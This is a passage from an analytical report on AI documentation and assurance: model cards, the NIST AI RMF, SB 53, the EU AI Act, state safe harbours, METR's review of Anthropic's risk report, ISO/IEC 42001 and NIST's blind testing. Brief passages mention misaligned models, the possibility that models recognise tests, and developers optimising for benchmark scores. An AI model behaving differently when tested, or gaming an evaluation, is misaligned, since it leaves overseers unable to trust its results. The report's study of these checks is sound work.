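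Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often staff overrule a tool, and gives an example from Medicare, which is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A developer's model card could not have included this figure, because it depends on what happened after the system went into use.

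### Disclosure duties in California and the European Union

While ONC was removing its requirement, two disclosure laws for developers of general-purpose models took effect. The table compares them with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which apply later.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act: general-purpose models | EU AI Act: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Mainly providers of systems for listed uses or regulated products |
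| Main document | Transparency report | Technical documentation, for which the EU offers a Model Documentation Form | Technical documentation under Annex IV |
| Who can read it | The public | Regulators, and in part companies that build on the model | Regulators |
| Highest fine for failing to provide it | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same, but the lower amount for small companies |
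| Start | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must include the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

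Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also report the results of the assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the statute doesn't require them to hire any. They must publish their safety frameworks and follow them.

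SB 53 lets a company publish the disclosures it requires in a system card or model card, which the largest developers already published before the law. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may remove trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

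The law would make it riskier to publish a card weeks after a release, as Google and xAI did in 2025. However, giving others access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A company could try to use this exception for an "experimental" release, but that would be hard to justify when any member of the public can use the model for ordinary work.

Only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, and only from the larger developers. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. A large developer may therefore care more about publicity or the attorney general's attention than about the fine. SB 53 is also of little use to a hospital or employer that wants subgroup results, because the tests it requires concern catastrophes.

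**General-purpose models in the EU.** The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. This threshold is a thousandth of California's, so the EU covers many more developers. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of these models must keep technical documentation up to date, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

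The Model Documentation Form is part of a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers use it to record the model's architecture and size, its licence and intended uses, how they trained it, the data, and the computing power and energy used. The form marks who should receive each item. For example, a company building a product on the model is entitled to know which inputs it accepts, while the figures on computing power are for regulators.

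Companies that sign the code agree to answer requests from such customers within 14 days and to keep the documentation for ten years. They do not have to publish the form. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

Unlike Google's model card, the form has no section for test results by group, though it asks for detail about training, which developers prefer to keep secret. Developers have to document their evaluations only if the model is powerful enough for the EU to class it as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, do not have to prepare the main technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. They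 must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, much larger than California's.

**High-risk systems in the EU.** Annex IV comes closer to the original purpose of model cards. It applies to a finished system with a particular use, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses loan applications. The provider must describe the system's purpose, design, data, human oversight and risk management, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale.

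The provider must also state how accurate the system is for the specific people or groups it is meant to be used on. It must explain its choice of metrics, record any potentially discriminatory effects it measured, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A dated report could show whether the bank in the earlier example set its fairness limit before or after seeing the result.

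For most of the stand-alone uses on the EU's list, the provider checks its own compliance, without an outside body. Regulators can ask for the documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years. A provider that gives them incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can face a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in May. According to Dhiman, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The EU kept the main requirements, so companies know what to prepare. Dhiman also warns against treating the AI RMF as a substitute for complying with the AI Act. The Act regulates systems that companies place on the market, and a well-run risk management programme does not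 show that a particular system complies.

### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Companies that developed AI for these decisions had to give their business customers enough information to assess its effects, and the legislature named model cards as one way to provide this information.

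The law also contained an affirmative defence, which let a company avoid liability if it proved that it had found and corrected the violation itself and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The discovery had to come from feedback the company had encouraged, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, or an internal review. The law named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as recognised frameworks.

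For example, suppose a lender's internal review found that its model unfairly rejected older applicants. If the lender corrected the model and could show that it followed the AI RMF, it could raise the defence in a lawsuit by the attorney general. Following the framework would not be enough if the lender had never noticed the problem.

Colorado legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. Dhiman reports that the state then repealed and replaced the law in 2026. Dhiman describes the defence as a feature of the original statute, so following the AI RMF may not protect a company under the replacement.

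Texas still has a safe harbour in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act is narrower than Colorado's original law. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to unlawfully discriminate, for instance, or to encourage self-harm or crime. Unequal results for a protected group do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate.

A company can escape liability in Texas if it discovers a violation through outside feedback, testing, or following a state agency's guidelines. It can also rely on an internal review, but only if it substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework. The law names NIST's profile for generative AI rather than the AI RMF itself, which is odd because the law also covers ordinary scoring models. However, companies may use another nationally or internationally recognised framework, which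 should include the AI RMF.

The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The company has to explain in writing how it corrected the problem and change its policies to prevent another. Fines range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not.

Both states tied their protection to the latest version of the NIST document. A federal edit, such as the current revision of the AI RMF, could therefore change what a company must do to qualify, without a vote in the state's legislature.

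### Whether safe harbours reward work or paperwork

The argument for a safe harbour is that it reduces the legal risk of testing a model for discrimination, since a test may produce evidence against the company that runs it. If the lender in the example had no defence, its report on older applicants could become the attorney general's strongest evidence, and its lawyers might advise it not to run the test. A safe harbour also gives smaller companies a clearer idea of what the law expects, since few of them can afford to work out for themselves what "reasonable care" means.

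There is a precedent in computer security. In 2018 Ohio gave companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, including NIST's.

The argument against this legal protection is that the AI RMF is a poor test of whether a company deserves it. As the example of the two banks showed, companies can follow the framework and still reach opposite decisions about the same model. "Substantially complies" is hard to define because the framework has no pass mark. A company could hire consultants to write policies under all four functions, change nothing about its models and still have impressive documentation to show a court.

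The simulated test of the framework gives this worry some support, because most responses turned the framework into tasks without plausibly reducing risk. If real companies behaved similarly, a defence based on completed tasks alone would protect many companies that had not reduced risk.

The details of the statute therefore matter more than which framework it names. Colorado's original defence was better designed because it required companies to find and correct the violation as well as follow the framework. Texas's defence refers only to discovery, although the 60-day period gives companies a separate reason to correct the problem. Because Texas punishes only intentional discrimination, companies there also have little legal reason to look for unintentional discrimination, the kind a disaggregated evaluation is most likely to find.

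Legislators could make paperwork alone less useful to companies by asking for evidence that is difficult to produce afterwards. A company claiming the defence might have to show dated test results, the limit it set before the test, and the change it made when the system failed. Texas already has some power to do this. When investigating a complaint, its attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, training data, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. A model card contains most of this information, so a company that had written an honest one before the complaint would find the demand much easier to answer.

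## What a completed template certifies

A company that wrote an honest model card before a complaint can answer the Texas attorney general quickly, but somebody still has to decide what the card proves. Strictly speaking, a completed template certifies nothing, because no authorised body has issued it. A reader who sees full sections and tables of results may still conclude that the system is fit for use. That conclusion depends on five premises:

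- The statements in the template are true.
- The tests measure what matters for the intended use.
- The tested version is the one people are using.
- The results meet a threshold that somebody has justified.
- Somebody would have acted if the results had fallen short.

### What each template contributes

If any premise is false, the system may still be fit for use, but the completed template is no longer a good reason to think so. Small doubts also add up. If a buyer is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

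The three templates support different premises.

| Premise | Model card | AI RMF | Fairness checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statements are true | Some support: outsiders can repeat tests on public data | Some support: regular assessments, though employees may do them | None: the team judges its own answers |
| The tests measure what matters | Some support: authors explain their metrics and groups | Strong support: the organisation studies the use and the people affected | Some support, for fairness only |
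| The tested version is the one in use | Some support: version and date | Strong support: the organisation tracks risks after release | Strong support: the team assesses the production system and reviews it after launch |
| The results meet a justified threshold | None | Some support: the organisation records its risk tolerance | Some support: the team sets its own fairness criteria |
| Somebody would have acted | None | Strong support: executives are responsible, and staff can switch the system off | Some support: the team sets up a process for withdrawal |

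"Strong support" here means that an organisation that did the work properly would have evidence to show, though outsiders seldom see it. The model card supports the fewest premises, but it is the only one of the three that outsiders can usually read.

A completed template can contain false statements even if its author is honest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment of its own models, describes an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. When Anthropic later noticed the gap, it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though the rating stayed within "low". Anyone describing that safeguard in a system card during those months could have completed every section in good faith and still misled readers.

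A version number helps a buyer check that the developer tested the same model, but the product's settings also affect its results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights but score differently because of their safeguards. A hospital that changes the score at which an alarm sounds also changes the system's error rates, even though the version number stays the same.

None of the templates contains a justified threshold. The two banks that followed the AI RMF and reached opposite decisions had each recorded a limit, but neither had to convince an outsider that it was right. A hospital could justify a limit on missed cases by showing how many its nurses would catch without the software, but this would take a study of the nurses, which no developer can supply on a model card.

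Evidence that somebody would have acted on a bad result is hard to obtain when no bad result occurred. A written plan for withdrawing a product is weak evidence. A past case in which the organisation delayed or restricted a release because of a bad result is better evidence, and some recent system cards describe such cases.

### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic, which sells software for patients' records, supplies hospitals with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, outside researchers found that the program performed much worse than Epic had reported. If Epic had filled in every section of a model card using its own results, the card would still have been complete after the researchers published their findings.

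A difference of this kind does not prove that a developer's figures were false, because two groups of researchers can honestly test the same program and get very different results. A hypothetical sepsis alarm illustrates this.

Suppose the alarm sounds for 80 of 100 patients who have sepsis, and the developer reports that it catches 80% of cases. In 35 of those 80 cases, a doctor had already noticed the infection and started treatment. An outside researcher who counts only the alarms that came before treatment would report 45%. Both figures are correct, but the second is more useful to a hospital that wants an early warning.

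The mix of patients matters as well. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common sepsis is:

correct share = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Let *s* be the share of sepsis patients for whom the alarm sounds, *f* the share of other patients for whom it sounds, and *p* the share of all patients who have sepsis. Suppose *s* is 80% and *f* is 10% both in the developer's test and at a hospital that buys the alarm.

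| | Developer's test | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 30% |

The alarm's error rates are the same in both places, but about seven in ten alarms at the hospital are false. Nurses may start to ignore the alarm, and it will then help fewer patients than the 45% figure suggests.

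A good model card would help the hospital foresee this. If the developer had reported that one in five patients in the test data had sepsis, the hospital could compare that rate with the one on its own wards and do the calculation above. The hospital could not learn from the card how its nurses would respond.

The AI RMF would help more, because it also applies to organisations that buy AI. Under Map, the hospital would describe its patients and how staff would use the alarm. Under Measure, it would test the alarm on its own records before relying on it. It could do all this with no help from Epic beyond access to the software. The fairness checklist would help less, since a team could find that the alarm performed equally across groups even if it performed badly for all of them.

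The US disclosure rule for health software, which came after the 2021 study, left it to others to repeat a developer's tests. The government has since decided to remove the rule. A hospital that wants an independent check still has to run a test itself or find someone who has.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside researchers could test Epic's predictor because hospitals were using it, but few outsiders can check a statement about work inside an AI company. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second regular report on the risks of its models, covering February to July. The report goes much further than a model card, but it is still a company's account of its own systems.

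According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, and that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR, the nonprofit that had contributed to the Mythos system cards, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

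METR complained that the public report understated the acceleration. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the estimate of 1.97, but a reader who saw only that phrase could have imagined 1.3 or 1.5 and could not have known how uncertain the estimate was. An organisation can mislead readers of a model card in the same way by reporting an error rate as "below 10%" when its estimate is 9.9%.

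The figure matters because it is so close to Anthropic's threshold of 2 that a small change in method could decide whether the company had reached it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that the company's safety policy sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause, rather than, for example, an increase in computing power.

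METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models available on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the early warning, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. One of the statements that readers might have used to judge Anthropic's overall conclusion was therefore too reassuring, even though the review supported that conclusion.

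### What access made possible

METR could not have found the difference between the two versions without seeing the private one. It also had much more evidence to compare them with. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

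Some of the scores came from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models made that argument much harder to believe. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

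METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. This could be well before the public launch, so the date better indicated when a model began to help with research. It is an unusually clear case of the tested version differing from the one in use, since the company's researchers were already working with a newer generation of models than the one the public was reading about.

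The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the estimate as very loose evidence, since a researcher who prepares ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

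Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but the team would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than open-ended research. METR's results therefore make Anthropic's "less than two" look too confident, but they don't establish that the true figure was above 2.

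Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to report its main conclusions and to describe which redactions affected them. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

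Because of the redactions, readers must trust the evaluator instead of the developer. That is an improvement, because METR had less reason than Anthropic to understate the acceleration and was free to disagree. But a reader who doubts METR's judgement cannot repeat the work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

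An unredacted review can rest on much less evidence than a redacted one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed another part of the August report and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A buyer who compared only the two reviews' redaction notices might wrongly prefer the one based on less evidence.

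Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's new access as "employee-like" and says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. According to Brinsa, Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic quickly changed its view of whether it had met its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought the company had already crossed it. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The public had therefore been relying on a statement that was out of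 date within three months. The first filing came out before METR published its findings, so the dates do not show that the review caused the change.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

METR gave an opinion on a company's report, whereas a certificate involves a more formal system. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides that system into five layers. For example, a law might require AI systems to be fair. A standard would then define fairness, a procedure would set out how to assess it, and researchers would supply the tools and metrics. A certifier could confirm that a system had met the standard only once these four layers were in place.

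Agarwal and Nene place the AI RMF in the second layer, with the standards. A certifier using it to certify a loan model would therefore have a list of outcomes but no agreed tests for them and no pass mark. In case studies on fairness and AI incident reporting, Agarwal and Nene found that such assessment procedures were often missing elsewhere too.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, avoids the problem by certifying an organisation's AI management system instead. It was the first international standard to set requirements for such a system. Dhiman describes 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation must assess its risks, and also how people and society would be affected by any AI system that could have serious effects on them. It must also keep improving its procedures, using the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting that older standards use for quality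 and information security.

An auditor can check all of this without testing a model. To decide whether a company selling the invented sepsis alarm meets the standard, the auditor might ask for its impact assessment, the name of the person who approved it and the record of what happened when a hospital complained. If the company followed its procedures, it could receive a certificate even though seven in ten alarms at one hospital were false. The certificate would still be accurate, because it covers how the company manages the alarm, not how well the alarm works.

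This kind of certification gives the most support to the premise that somebody would act on a bad result, because an organisation that has to show an auditor its complaints and corrections will find it harder to have no process for handling them. It also gives some support to the premise about versions, because certificates usually last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. But a model can change many times between audits, and the developer remains responsible for checking each release.

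Many countries have a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, that checks certifiers. The accreditation body examines the certifier and the certifier examines the organisation, but only the organisation looks at its model's errors. A certificate from an unaccredited certifier may describe careful work, but nobody has checked the certifier.

Buyers also need to read a certificate's scope, the part of the organisation it covers. A large company might certify the division that sells an AI assistant for offices but not the one that makes medical software. A hospital that saw only the logo on the company's website would not know that the certificate excluded the medical software.

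An individual system can be certified. Agarwal and Nene cite an Indian standard for assessing, rating and certifying the fairness of AI systems. (Agarwal works for the country's telecommunications department, and the standard comes from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre.) A buyer would learn more about a particular model from such a certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 one, but only about its fairness. A hospital would need other evidence that the sepsis alarm was accurate.

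### What "AI RMF certification" can mean

NIST offers no certification for the AI RMF. A private company can still issue a document it calls an AI RMF certification, but the document's value depends on what the company examined.

A document recording that an employee has passed a course is evidence about that person's knowledge, but the employer may never have applied the framework. A document recording a consultant's review of the organisation's policies may be useful, but it gives the consultant's opinion, not NIST's. Such a review is not necessarily an audit, because a consultant who also wrote the policies would be judging their own work.

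Even a careful review against the NIST framework cannot show that an organisation meets a fixed set of requirements, because organisations choose which parts of the framework to use. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this problem. One seller of NIST framework certificates might require all 72 subcategories, another might accept the 20 that its customer found easiest, and both could call the result "certification".

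A buyer who receives one of these documents should ask for the list of subcategories, the evidence behind each one, and the rule for passing, and should ask whether any customer has ever failed. If the supplier cannot answer, the buyer would learn more from a plain self-assessment that includes the reasoning.

### Testing on data that developers have not seen

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models directly. According to NIST (2026), it runs the models in a sealed-off computing environment on data that their developers have not seen, so a model cannot score well just because the test questions were in its training data. None of the 13 companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index had given readers enough information to rule out that possibility.

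People can take part by providing data or a model. A data provider, such as a laboratory with unpublished images, supplies a dataset and a task that matters in its field, and learns how well leading models do on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST publishes the scores on a leaderboard, along with the model's name, the dataset, task, metric and a measure of uncertainty. Developers' own reports omit many of these details.

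NIST's AI evaluation programme is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as focused on safety, but the tests listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good score on the genomics test would be little evidence of whether a model gives dangerous medical advice.

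AITE strongly supports the premise that the reported results are true, since a neutral organisation runs the test. It gives some support to the premise that the tests measure what matters, because data providers choose tasks from their own fields. It does not settle the other premises. NIST tests the model it receives, which may differ from the product that a hospital buys. NIST sets no pass mark, and a developer with a poor score can keep selling the model. Participation is voluntary, so developers who expect to do badly may stay away.

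Keeping test data secret may also help less than it seems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Each model had six abilities, such as coding, communication and safety. Customers were satisfied if a model had the abilities they needed, while each benchmark's scores depended on its own mix of abilities. Over 40 rounds, developers learned from their scores which investments led to higher ones.

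On average, the benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the customers did, so a developer that pursued high scores neglected other things its customers wanted. When the researchers kept the benchmarks' contents private, the gap between scores and satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. Keeping a test secret makes it harder to cheat, but the test can still reward the wrong abilities.

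Dave and colleagues chose the customers' needs and the scoring rules themselves, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast. Their point still applies to a hospital reading a leaderboard, which should look at the task and the data before the score.

### The case for a public statement

The best argument for uncertified templates is that a public statement can be checked later and held against its author. The outside researchers could compare their results with those Epic had reported. If Epic had promised only that its predictor "supports clinical decisions", a poor result would have been embarrassing but would not have contradicted the claim. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" was open to criticism because it was also specific enough to check.

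Publishing a model card also lets many people check it. A certifier visits once a year with a fixed list of requirements, whereas researchers, competitors, journalists and customers can examine the card at any time and for any reason. They need no permission if the model and the test data are public. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, which is too many for certifiers to examine, and most do not justify the expense.

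A detailed statement can be more useful than a certificate, even when both are accurate, because buyers have different needs. A hospital with plenty of nurses may accept many false alarms, while one with fewer nurses may not. Each hospital can decide from the error rates on a model card, which a certificate that recorded only a pass would leave out.

Authors can make this checking easier by separating their claims, so that a critic can dispute one and accept the rest. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, from "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to the claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It also includes a section on limitations, where Anthropic considers, among other possibilities, that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

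A false model card can damage its author's reputation, and the law can add a penalty, as California's does for false statements about catastrophic risk. An author who said nothing would be harder to sue, which is one reason rules against false statements work better alongside a duty to disclose.

The defence is weaker when nobody has the means or the motive to check. The outside researchers needed patients' records to test Epic's predictor, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A rural clinic has neither the staff nor the bargaining power for such checks, and a job applicant rejected by a hiring model may not know the model exists, so a false statement can go uncorrected for years. A correction also comes too late for anyone the system has already harmed.

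A second difficulty is that critics can disprove only definite statements. A developer who publishes exact figures takes a risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Many model cards warn only that a model "may generate harmful content", which is too vague to disprove. Buyers can change this by refusing to accept such wording. The claim that a sepsis alarm "works well in most hospitals" is of little use to them. The claim that "version 3 sounded before treatment began for 45 of 100 sepsis patients at two named hospitals" is less flattering, but a third hospital could test it within a few months.
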